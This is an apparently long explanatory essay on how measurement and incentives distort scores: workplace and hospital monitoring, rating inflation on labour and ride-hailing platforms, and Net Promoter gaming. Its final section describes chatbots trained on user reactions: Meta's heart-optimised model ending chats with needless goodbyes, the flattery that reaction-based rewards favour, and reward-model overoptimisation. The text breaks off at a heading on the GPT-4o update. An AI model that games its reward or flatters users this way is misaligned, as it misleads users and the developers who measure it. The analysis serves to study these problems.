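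Whether this argument succeeds depends on what depression is. If depression is purely biological, the worker's new understanding can't change how depressed she is, though it may help her report it more accurately. If depression consists partly of how she sees herself and her future, a new understanding may change the depression itself. Irritation during a phone call seems less open to reinterpretation, although she might still decide that she was really tired.

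The argument that people are the authority on their own feelings does not cover careless answers or answers chosen to please a researcher, because those do not express what the person thinks about her condition. Initial elevation, in which first ratings are higher than later ones, is a harder case. A worker who first rates her anxiety at 3 on Tuesday and then at 2 on Wednesday may be sincere both times, even if she felt exactly the same on both days. Accepting her as the authority on her feelings does not settle which number the researcher should use.

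## Whether reactions fade under continuous monitoring

Unlike a questionnaire, a camera can run for months without interrupting people, so researchers and employers often hope that people will soon forget it. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, a review by a specialist task force, lists habituation, the fading of a reaction to measurement as the measurement continues, among the ways to limit the Hawthorne effect. If habituation were fast and complete, the call-centre employer could get valid warmth scores by waiting a few weeks.

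To find out whether workers' reactions to a recorder fade, an employer would need to follow their behaviour over time and compare it with how they behave when nobody is recording. The workers' word that the recorder no longer bothers them would not be enough. Without the comparison, steady behaviour could still reflect a lasting reaction to being recorded. Toledo and colleagues found little change in people's activity over a week with a motion sensor, but they note that people might have decided to exercise for half an hour every day because of the study.

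Suppose that after three months the call-centre worker says she no longer notices the recorder. At least three different things could have happened.

| What has happened | What the recorder picks up | If the employer switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| She behaves as she did before | As much irritation as before | Nothing changes |
| A friendly tone has become a habit | Less irritation | She still sounds friendly, at least for a while |
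| She now complains about callers in the stairwell | Less irritation | She complains at her desk again |

The distortion is gone only if the monitored person behaves as she did before monitoring began. A friendly tone may become a habit that takes her no thought, but it still keeps the program from detecting her irritation.

### Recorders and trackers

Some of the most reassuring evidence comes from studies of the Electronically Activated Recorder, a device that people clip to their clothes. It typically records 30 seconds of sound every 12.5 minutes, and the wearer can't tell when. In *An empirical analysis of the obtrusiveness of and participants' compliance*, Mehl and Holleran (2007) studied 96 students who wore it for 48 hours. In *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, Manson and Robbins (2017) compared them with students who wore it for 72 hours, along with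 a large button reading "This conversation may be recorded". On average, the 72 students who finished the newer study rated how intrusive the device was for them at about 1.8 out of 5, and less than 2 per cent of their recorded conversations mentioned the study.

Neither result shows that the students behaved naturally. They could have watched their language around the recorder without mentioning it, and the researchers had no unrecorded conversations for comparison. The students with the button found the recorder less intrusive than the earlier students had, but talked about it more. The button may have prompted some of that talk, but reported comfort is a poor substitute for observing behaviour. The volunteers may also have been unusually relaxed, since they scored lower than other students on a personality trait that includes anxiety.

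Activity trackers give better information about timing because they record behaviour day by day. Toledo and colleagues describe a ten-day study in which women took about 796 more steps on the first day than on later days. Older adults in another study sat less for the first two or three days, then gradually returned towards their usual habits. This resembles the high first answers people often give to questionnaires, but here a sensor recorded the change. Teenagers in *Is wearing a pedometer associated with higher physical activity among adolescents?* became less active over four days of wearing a monitor, even after the researchers allowed for weekends.

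The decline can also be slower. In *Physical activity patterns, adherence to using a wearable activity tracker*, 75 people wore a Fitbit for 12 weeks. They averaged 11,162 steps a day in the second week and 9,589 in the eleventh. Their enthusiasm for the device may have worn off, but a change in the weather could also explain the decline. A researcher who discarded only the first two or three days would have left most of the decline in the data.

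### Observers in hospitals

Hospitals provide a better baseline, because electronic dispensers can count every use of hand rub whether or not an observer is present. *Out of sight, out of mind*, by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, compared these counts with the movements of auditors who openly watched two transplant wards for an hour at a time. Staff used the dispensers nearest the auditor 9.86 times an hour, and 3.98 times an hour when no auditor was there. The effect lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left.

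People can keep reacting to observation even after years of it. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, studied a German intensive care unit where specialists had long been observing hand hygiene and giving staff feedback. While a student watched, staff cleaned their hands on 70 per cent of the occasions that called for it. Dispenser use returned to its usual level as soon as the student left. Rahe and colleagues estimate that the unobserved rate was 53 per cent. Their counts suggest about 47 per cent, because dispenser use fell by a third, from 3.9 to 2.6 times per patient per hour.

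The amount of hand rub staff used each time did seem to be a habit, as it was almost the same with an observer (2.9 millilitres) as without one (2.8 millilitres). They had apparently learned how many times to press the lever and no longer thought about it, but whether they pressed it at all still depended on the presence of an observer.

These observers came and went, so each visit gave staff a fresh reminder. Staats, Dai and colleagues examined continuous monitoring in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*. Caregivers in 71 hospital units wore radio badges that recorded when each of them used a dispenser. UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that daily use per bed jumped from 28.4 to 46 when the tracking began, while use among caregivers without badges did not change. Use among those with badges kept rising until the twentieth month, then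 slowly declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of tracking, which was still far above the level before the badges.

Some units later stopped tracking individuals but continued to count dispenser use. Use fell to 28.4 times per bed per day, below the 35 recorded before tracking, so the caregivers had not formed a lasting habit even after years of practice. WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* reports that Staats and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, suspect tracking had replaced the staff's own motivation to clean their hands. *Hand hygiene compliance of healthcare workers* describes a surgical department where staff also returned quickly to their old routines once a feedback programme ended.

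Hand rubbing, like a work smile, is easy to produce at will and likely to please the observer, though it is not an emotional display. The hospital evidence is therefore probably a better guide to smiles than to heart rate.

### Moving behaviour out of range

People who cannot remove a recorder can still change how they behave in front of it. Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, installed video cameras and microphones in ten Finnish households and logged their use of computers, phones and televisions. The results cover the first six months. The 12 participants filled in monthly questionnaires about stress, and the system caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or anger in all but one of them, according to *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), a university press release.

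In Oulasvirta and colleagues' study of surveillance at home, participants' reactions levelled off after about three months. The researchers attribute this to the participants' control over what the system could record. Almost all of them had changed their behaviour, some by hiding activities from the sensors and others by moving them outside the home. One household left the study at six months because it found the loss of privacy unbearable. So people can become accustomed to surveillance they oppose, as the researchers put it, while the recordings capture less and less of their private lives.

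The sample was small and made up of volunteers who had answered an advertisement. People who strongly dislike cameras would not have applied, so other households might have hidden more. But the cameras recorded nudity and sex, which people have more reason to hide than a bad mood, so workers may go to less trouble to conceal their feelings.

Employees usually find it harder to avoid monitoring and have more to lose. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compares 30 interviews about smart homes in Jordan from 2022 with 28 from 2025. Sixteen people took part in both rounds. Between the two rounds, families came to treat cameras as a normal convenience, while domestic workers adapted to closer monitoring and resisted only in limited ways. Migrant domestic workers in Jordan cannot resign or change employers without their employer's written permission.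 A worker in that position has good reason not to complain about a camera, so her silence is very weak evidence that she has forgotten it.

Other interviews suggest that people can also keep performing while they are constantly monitored. A domestic worker in Britain, quoted in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), said, "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself." Workers interviewed for *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) felt they had to appear active even when they had nothing to do. Some worked under programs that analysed their audio and video and marked them down for reasons the workers considered unrealistic. These accounts come from people with grievances and include no measurements of their behaviour before the cameras arrived, so they can't show how common such performance is or how long it lasts.

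At the call centre, a worker might wait until she is off the recorded line before telling a colleague what she thinks of a caller. The program would then detect fewer signs of irritation each month, although she was just as irritated. The employer could discover the problem by comparing the scores with an anonymous survey, but more sensitive software could not detect remarks that the microphone never picked up.

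### A model with two parts

Much of this evidence makes sense if a distorted score has two sources that change differently over time. Awareness of the recorder fades, while the incentive lasts as long as the stakes do and may have more effect as people learn what the scorer rewards. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented:

D(t) = A × 2^(−t/h) + w × L(t)

D(t) is the number of points by which a worker's warmth score is too high after t weeks. A is her initial reaction to the recorder, and h is the number of weeks it takes to halve. w is the number of points the stakes would add if she knew exactly what the program rewarded, and L(t) is how much she has learned about what it rewards, from 0 to 1.

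Suppose A starts at 8 and halves every week. The employer pays a bonus, and w is 10. L starts at 0.4 because the worker can guess that the program gives higher scores when she sounds like she is smiling. The gap between L and 1 then halves every four weeks.

| Weeks of recording | Awareness part | Incentive part | Total distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
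| 2 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

A run-in period, in which people wear or face the device before their data are used, works well if there is no bonus. The only distortion then comes from people knowing they are measured, and it falls to half a point after four weeks. A run-in also helps if some workers get used to the recorder faster than others, because it gives the slower ones time to catch up.

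With the bonus, the same run-in removes less than half of the distortion. The total distortion falls for about three weeks and then starts to rise. An employer who checked the scores after a month would see them settling down and might conclude that the workers had forgotten the recorder, when they were getting better at performing for it. A run-in also doesn't help with complaints that workers have moved to the stairwell, since they will still be complaining there in week five.

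Some evidence suggests that people react more to being observed when they know what is being measured. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that hand hygiene was 7 to 16 percentage points higher under open than under covert observation in studies before 2009. The gap was 30 to 34 points in studies after 2009, when a set of rules called the Five Moments became standard. Staff who had learned those rules would have known when an observer expected them to clean their hands, but the studies also differed in other ways.

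The model is too simple to explain the hospital badge results, where the reaction grew for 20 months and then shrank. Perhaps the caregivers gradually realised that little depended on their own records, which would lower w. They may also have grown tired of the extra effort. For a worker who stiffens in front of a microphone, A would be negative.

### What brings the reaction back

A reaction that has faded can return when something reminds people of the measurement. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, an electronic system monitored hand hygiene around the clock in a Brazilian intensive care unit. It recorded staff cleaning their hands on 70.6 per cent of occasions when a human observer was present and 40.3 per cent when none was. The staff had either got used to the electronic system or never reacted much to it, but they still reacted to a person.

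People who are used to one tracker may still react to a new one. *Measurement Reactivity to Hip-Worn Accelerometry Among Adolescent Females* (Carson, Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 107 teenagers who had been wearing a Fitbit for months. When researchers asked them to wear a second tracker on the hip for a week, the Fitbit recorded 7,228 steps a day, compared with 6,980 on other days. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and there was no clear change in more vigorous exercise.

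Visible feedback continually reminds people that they are being measured. The pedometer study cites a small experiment in which young adolescents who could see their step counts walked more than those with sealed counters. A warmth score on the call-centre worker's screen would remind her of the recording on every call and teach her what the program rewards, so it could keep both parts of the distortion high.

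Who is watching also matters. In the German unit, a well-known hygiene specialist had regularly recorded rates of 80 to 85 per cent, compared with the student's 70. Staff may have cared more about the specialist's opinion, but the specialist's visits took place over several years, so this is not a controlled comparison.

An event with consequences for workers would probably increase the distortion more than any reminder. Suppose that in week four a manager plays a recorded call at a disciplinary hearing, and everyone at the call centre hears about it. In the model, the awareness part returns to 8 points. If the workers also decide that the recordings matter more than they had thought, w might rise from 10 to 15, and the total distortion would rise from 7.5 points to 18.5. The shock would fade within a few weeks, but the workers would still know that recordings can be used to discipline them.

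## Why satisfaction scores and star ratings drift upward

Customer ratings add a second person who can distort the score. When a caller rates a call-centre worker from 1 to 5, the rating is meant to measure the caller's satisfaction, but the worker's employer uses it to decide her bonus. She can raise the rating by asking for a 5. The caller can also raise it unprompted, because he doesn't want to get her into trouble.

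Average ratings on several online marketplaces have risen for years. Customers may be more satisfied, or they may be giving higher ratings for the same satisfaction. Economists call the second possibility reputation inflation. It makes ratings from different years hard to compare. Once most workers have the top rating, it also hides differences between them.

### Nine years of ratings in one labour market

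The most detailed evidence comes from *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020), a study of a large website where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. After each contract, the employer rates the worker from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including skills and communication, and future employers can see the weighted average. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33 to 85 per cent. Ratings also rose on four other marketplaces, including a home-sharing site.

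To separate inflation from better service, Filippas and colleagues looked for measures of satisfaction that gave employers less reason to be kind. One was a private question on the website's feedback form. The website promised not to show the answers to workers or other employers. The question first asked whether the employer would hire the worker again. About 15 per cent of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28 per cent still gave a public rating of about four stars or more. Employers who were satisfied in private almost never gave a bad public rating.

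In June 2014 the website changed the private question to a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, private scores fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly. Better service could not easily explain both changes.

Private scores covered only a short period, so the researchers also used the written reviews. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the star rating from the words, then applied it to later ones. The average star rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 over the whole period, but the rating predicted from the words rose only to 4.25. By this estimate, the remaining 0.61 stars, about 68 per cent of the rise, were inflation.

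That percentage is uncertain. Training the program on a later set of reviews gave 57 per cent, and a 2017 draft by Filippas and colleagues put the share at no less than 35 to 45 per cent. The abstract of their 2022 journal article states only that inflation explains much of the increase. Written praise can inflate too, which would make these estimates too low. One employer described a freelancer's work as the "most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But a program that predicts ratings from short, ambiguous texts tends to give predictions close to the average, so it may miss some real improvement and make the estimates too high.

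A simpler comparison, which doesn't depend on the program, is between reviews that used the same words in different years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Reviews with common words of praise also had higher ratings in 2015. Better service probably doesn't explain the one-star increase for work that employers called "terrible" in both years.

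### How kindness makes four stars harmful

Mildly disappointed employers gain little by saying so. A low rating could keep the worker from getting future jobs, and the employer may feel guilty or fear an angry reply. Quartz describes the same discomfort among Uber passengers. Some people therefore give one star more than they think the work deserves. This raises the average, so a rating that used to look respectable now looks like criticism. That rating then harms the worker more, so more people avoid giving it.

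In an invented example, the call centre's service never changes, and callers' honest ratings would be 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars in equal numbers. Callers know the current average and dislike rating below it. In each round, half of the ratings that would have been below the latest average move up by one star, and the next round starts from these higher ratings.

| Round | Average rating | Share of 5s | A rating of 4 is |
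|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 25% | above average |
| 1 | 3.75 | 25% | above average |
| 2 | 3.94 | 25% | above average |
| 3 | 4.06 | 25% | below average |
| 4 | 4.44 | 55% | below average |
| 5 | 4.66 | 73% | below average |
| 6 | 4.80 | 84% | below average |

For three rounds, the only change is that callers stop giving 2s and 3s. Then the average passes 4, so a 4 becomes a bad rating, and the share of 5s more than doubles in a single round. By round 6, the ratings are close to pooling, where callers all give the same rating whatever they thought of the call. 84 per cent give a 5, though only 25 per cent thought the call deserved one.

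In the formal model that Filippas and colleagues propose, inflation can stop before everyone gives the top rating. An employer who has received bad work can report it honestly or give a good rating anyway. Honesty is worth *b* to the employer. A bad rating costs the worker Δ*w* in future pay, and employer *i* feels a fraction *c*ᵢ of that loss, through guilt or the worker's complaints. The employer therefore gives a false good rating if

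*b* ≤ *c*ᵢΔ*w*.

In this simple version, inflation makes a bad rating less harmful. Suppose half the workers do a good job 80 per cent of the time, the other half do so 20 per cent of the time, and a good job is worth 1. If every employer is honest, a worker with a good rating earns 0.36 more than one with a bad rating. As fewer employers rate honestly, the gap shrinks towards 0.18, because many workers get good ratings for bad work. Fewer employers lie when the penalty is smaller, so inflation slows down.

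The model differs from the spiral because it has only two ratings, and a bad one always means bad work. On a five-star scale, the meaning of a 4 can change from "good" to "disappointing". The researchers include that change in their verbal account, and they also explore versions of the model with different assumptions.

A later change to the website helps test whether people inflate ratings to protect workers. In March 2015, after ten months of collecting private scores, the website announced that it would show each worker's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after five new scores, so workers could not tell who had given which score. Private scores immediately began to rise, but the written reviews became hardly more positive. According to the researchers' preferred estimate, the gap between actual scores and those predicted from the text grew by 0.07 points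 at once and by another 0.011 points a month, which would come to about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale after a year.

The effect was small, and it probably arose because most employers didn't want to damage a worker's prospects. They are unlikely to have feared retaliation, since workers could not identify a harsh employer. Filippas and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that workers began telling employers how much the private scores now mattered.

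Product ratings are consistent with this explanation. People don't feel guilty about giving a product a bad rating, and the researchers cite studies in which product ratings were more spread out and average ratings on Amazon fell over time.

### Drivers, hosts and passengers

In early 2017, nearly 90 per cent of trips in Chicago with UberX, Uber's main service, had a five-star rating. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) cites a 2015 study in which almost 95 per cent of Airbnb hosts averaged between 4.5 and 5 stars.

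Drivers can lose their work if their average rating falls too low. According to a 2015 report cited by Garg and Johari, a driver with an average of 4.6 was at risk. In slides for Minnesota officials, Uber (2023) gave a minimum of 4.5 for Minneapolis and St Paul and called it the lowest in the country. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) still sets a minimum for each city, without giving the numbers, and warns drivers who come close to it. Four stars for a pleasant trip is therefore below the minimum, and a driver whose passengers all gave four stars would lose access to the app.

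Uber averages a driver's last 500 ratings, so a single 4 in place of a 5 lowers the average by only 0.002 stars. Passengers who worry that a low rating will make a driver lose the job greatly overestimate their influence, but if they all give 5s for this reason, the ratings can still lose most of their information.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber would begin removing passengers whose own ratings stayed too low after several warnings. When both sides rate each other, each has a reason to rate generously, either in the hope of a good rating in return or to avoid revenge.

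Platforms can prevent direct retaliation by hiding both ratings until both people have submitted them. The labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied had this system from the start, but its ratings still inflated. They cite research that found the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2 per cent when Airbnb introduced the system. eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. This reportedly made the ratings more informative and buyers more satisfied, so retaliation had probably been part of the problem there.

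#### Better service

High ratings can also result from good service. Stanford's *How Uber steers its drivers toward better performance* (2025) describes a study of about 6.9 million UberX rides in Chicago by Susan Athey, Juan Camilo Castillo and Bharat Chandar. They had data from drivers' phones on speed, braking and phone use, which a kind passenger can't inflate. Passengers tended to rate safer trips higher. Drivers who were warned about low ratings drove more steadily, used their phones less and took more efficient routes. They continued to drive better after Uber told them they were no longer at risk.

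Some of these drivers might have improved without a warning, since a driver is most likely to get one after an unusually bad run. The study's randomised experiment avoids this problem by comparing drivers who could see detailed data about their own trips with a control group. Those who could see their data improved more, and the worst drivers improved most. *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, the journal article on this research, also reports in its abstract that feedback on past driving helped low performers in particular.

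Average ratings may also rise because the worst providers leave, even if every customer rates honestly. Drivers whom Uber removed for low ratings had been driving significantly worse than average. Eschenbaum and Liebert (2021), in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, found that sellers with low ratings soon left an online market for illegal drugs, while those with high ratings tended to stay.

This cannot be the whole explanation in the labour market. Ratings rose just as much among workers on their first contract, who had not yet had a chance to leave because of a bad rating. They also rose among employers on their first contract, in both cheap and expensive jobs, and within each of the two most common types of work. The written reviews suggest that improvement, departures and inflation all happened at once, since the ratings predicted from the reviews' words also rose, though more slowly than the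 actual ratings.

The Chicago results also show that inflated ratings can still identify the worst performers, much as not smiling was still a sign of discontent in the smile game.

### Staff who ask for a ten

Workers can also push scores up themselves, without relying on customers' sympathy. Many companies use the Net Promoter Score, which asks customers how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend the company to a friend or colleague. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer between 0 and 6. Answers of 7 or 8 add nothing to the score, so workers have a good reason to persuade a fairly happy customer to give a 9.

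Suppose that 40 of a car dealer's 100 customers would answer 9 or 10, another 40 would answer 7 or 8, and 20 would give a lower number. The dealer's score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer below 7, which is 20. If the salespeople persuade half of the middle group to answer 9, the score rises to 40. If they also avoid sending the survey to the 20 unhappiest customers, 60 of the remaining 80 answer 9 or 10, and the score rises to 75, even though no customer is any happier.

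Fred Reichheld, the consultant who introduced the score in 2003, has since criticised companies for tying front-line bonuses to it. He complained that staff pleaded with customers for a 10, saying they could lose their jobs, or offered rewards such as free oil changes. He intended the score to help companies learn from customers, but workers who need a 10 to keep their jobs have no incentive to find out why a customer would have scored them lower.

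From June 2014, the labour market privately asked employers how likely they were to recommend the freelancer to a friend or colleague, which is almost the same as the Net Promoter question. The scores rose after the website began to publish them, even though the new system did not tie bonuses directly to them. When a company does pay its staff bonuses for the score, they have a reason to plead for high ratings, which customers then have a reason to give.

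### What the platform gains

A platform that earns a commission on each sale may not want to stop rating inflation. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025), in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard*, model a marketplace where some sellers deliver what they promise and others take the money and deliver nothing. The platform labels each seller good or bad, sometimes wrongly. Buyers see only the label, and sellers gradually copy whichever behaviour earns more.

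Let α be the chance that an honest seller gets a good label, and β the chance that a dishonest one does. If *r* is what each side gains from an honest sale, measured against the 1 that a buyer loses to a dishonest seller, the share of active sellers who are honest settles at

(1 − β) / (*r*(1 − α) + 1 − β).

With α = 0.9 and *r* = 0.85, about 91 per cent of sellers are honest when β is 0.1, and 88 per cent when β is 0.4. The platform's revenue still rises with β, because dishonest sellers with good labels sell more and the platform takes a commission on those sales too. But if sellers also pay a commission of 0.72 on each sale, the market collapses once β passes about 0.42, because honest selling no longer earns enough and buyers stop trusting any seller.

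If more accurate labels cost money, the platform has even less reason to provide them, and it may gain by paying to make labels less accurate. The incentive can reverse if the platform can set its own commission. A high commission leaves honest sellers little profit, so the platform may earn most by investing in accurate labels that keep those sellers in the market.

In the model, a platform can profit from flattering labels, but that doesn't show that any real platform inflates them on purpose. The labour platform in Filippas and colleagues' study repeatedly tried to get franker ratings. Uber's policies are harder to interpret. Uber excludes low ratings that passengers give because of traffic or prices, and its 2026 policy also excludes low ratings from passengers it considers overly negative or biased. Excluding ratings based on traffic makes a driver's average more accurate, but the policy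 doesn't mention excluding ratings from passengers who give everyone five stars, so the corrections it describes mostly push averages upwards.

### Changing what the top answer means

Garg and Johari tested whether different wording could make customers more discriminating. For 90 days in 2018, the online labour market that Filippas and colleagues had studied added an optional private question to its feedback form and randomly assigned clients to different versions of it. About 67,000 clients submitted feedback. Each version had six answers. The versions with verbal answers had more positive options than negative ones, so clients could be kind without choosing the top answer.

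| What the question asked | Lowest and highest answers | Average (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, in numbers | 0 and 5 | 4.59 |
| Overall rating, in adjectives | Terrible; best possible freelancer | 3.65 |
| Comparison with other freelancers hired | Worst hired; best hired | 3.76 |
| Comparison with expectations | Much worse than expected; beyond what the client could have expected | 3.34 |

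Raters chose the top answer 80.6 per cent of the time on the numerical scale, where it was a 5, but no more than 35.8 per cent of the time on the verbal scales. Garg and Johari suggest that people can give five stars for mediocre work without feeling dishonest because everyone knows that five stars now means "fine", whereas calling a mediocre worker the best they have ever hired would be an obvious lie.

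To test whether the lower ratings were more informative, the researchers checked which clients hired the same freelancer again. Freelancers given the top numerical rating were 1.18 times as likely as average to be rehired by that client, compared with 1.56 times for those rated on a verbal scale as the best the client had hired. Clients who gave a numerical rating below 5 almost never rehired the freelancer, whereas the chance of rehiring fell more gradually with each lower answer on the verbal scales. Unlike the numerical scale, the verbal scales therefore separated good freelancers from excellent ones.

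Clients were still generous when they compared freelancers with others they had hired, rating more than 80 per cent "above average" or better. Some clients saw a note that their answer would not affect the freelancer's score, but this made almost no difference (3.78 compared with 3.76). If guilt were the main reason for high ratings, the note should have lowered them. Perhaps clients did not believe it, or the wording already let them be honest without seeming cruel.

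The average rating showed no discernible inflation during the 90 days, whereas ratings on the website's numerical scale had risen from about 3.8 to 4.1 in the first three months after its launch in 2007. But most clients in the experiment gave only a few ratings. Among those who gave at least ten, scores rose gradually, by perhaps a full point after 100 ratings. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?*, a study of how reviewers change as they settle into an online community, also found that newcomers were less likely to inflate their ratings. A platform with many new customers might therefore keep its ratings informative for longer than one that relies on regulars.

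The experiment could not show whether the wording would still work if workers' incomes depended on the answers. If the call centre asked callers whether this was the best service they had ever received, it would probably get a wider range of answers at first. But if it then paid a bonus for each "best ever", the worker could end her calls by asking for that answer, just as she now asks for a 5.

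## Training AI systems on users' apparent satisfaction

Companies that run chatbots also collect ratings. Users can press a thumbs-up button or react to a message with a heart, and the company can then train the chatbot to produce replies that get more of these reactions. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the chatbot in whatever direction raises its score, much as the call-centre worker learns how to get a 5 from callers. The score can then become a less accurate measure of users' satisfaction, even if nobody is trying to distort it.

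### How a reaction becomes a reward

The company first labels each reply in a log of conversations by whether the user reacted to it, then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict the reaction from the conversation. The company needs these predictions because most users never react, and because training generates huge numbers of replies that no user will see. In the next step, called reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several replies to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more likely. When the company releases the new version, users' reactions to its replies can become labels for the next round.

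A score produced this way is a form of inferred satisfaction, and it can mislead the company in two ways. The reward model may give high scores to unusual replies that users would dislike. Or it may predict users' reactions correctly, but those reactions may be poor evidence of whether the chatbot helped them. Suppose a user asks whether her plan for a café is sound, and the chatbot calls it brilliant. She may sincerely give that reply a heart and lose her savings a year later. The company could find wrong predictions by trying the chatbot on some users and counting the hearts, but it could not find the bad advice that way.

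### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained its Meta AI chatbot on heart reactions. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later, even after the researchers adjusted for first-day use. This is only a correlation. Enthusiastic people may give more hearts and come back more often, whatever the quality of the replies.

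Users gave hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages. The researchers assembled a million examples, selected so that 10 per cent had hearts, and trained a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the chance that a reply would get one. They first tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. The model's average prediction for each version correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate at which real users gave hearts.

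They then trained three new versions that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, with both qualities estimated by reward models trained on the judgements of paid annotators. The researchers randomly assigned real users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
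|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise is well established, but the smaller rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 18.7 per cent. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many of them. The helpfulness figures come from a reward model, so they don't directly show that users got less help.

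Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish several times, it answered each message with another goodbye. Han and colleagues traced this to the training data. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one.

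This fits the causal type of Goodhart effect. When a conversation goes well, the user is more likely to give a heart, and the chatbot is more likely to have reached a friendly goodbye. Training made goodbyes more frequent without making conversations better.

However, the goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. If a "bye" doubled a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would produce about 2 per cent more hearts, but the actual increase was 28 per cent. The warmer tone probably accounts for much of the rest, and many users may have sincerely preferred it. The largest gains came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. But P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful only for improving tone and style. It also tended to penalise refusals,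 including appropriate ones, so they kept a separate reward for safety.

### How hard a company can push

The version with a weight of 0.1 got more hearts with little loss of helpfulness and no repetitive goodbyes, so the damage depended on how strongly Meta pursued the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), three researchers at OpenAI, had already measured this relationship in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. The gold model compared pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model's replies for a small model's score and checked how the gold model's score changed.

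The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score continued to rise. When the researchers generated n replies and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the gold score followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the language model's usual ones. α is the benefit of early optimisation, and β is how quickly overoptimisation cancels it. R peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d), where R also rises and then falls. The table uses the first formula with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

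| Replies to choose from (n) | Distance moved (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing the best of 60,000 replies is hardly better than choosing the best of four. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score could rise further when the reward model was larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models were barely better than guessing. Penalising the language model for moving far from its original replies, a common safeguard, had about the same effect as stopping the training early.

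They also considered which of Manheim and Garrabrant's four types could explain the fall in the gold score. Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors could not explain it, because selection would then have kept raising quality, as it did with the warmth scores. Either the errors had a different distribution or another type was involved.

Meta later saw a similar pattern with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a language model for the AI characters that people can chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before releasing a version, the team used reward models to estimate how often its replies beat those of the previous version. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65 per cent of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7 per cent on prompts from users but only 43.7 per cent on prompts from internal testing.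 When Meta tested it on the public, the share of people using the characters hardly changed, and active users used them 2.9 per cent less. The team now treats a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

The same team tried to predict users' reactions and concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the answer that followed, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also gave thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where flattery was common. The proportion of positive reactions varied greatly across activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict reactions from the activity rather than the quality of the reply. The predictions also depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

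Nie and colleagues therefore use the predicted reactions only as an additional score when choosing replies to use as training examples. Their main reward comes from annotators. This is more cautious than Meta's earlier work on hearts, but Meta still judges each version by how much people use it. A version that kept lonely people chatting late into the night could look like a success by that standard.

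### The GPT-4o update

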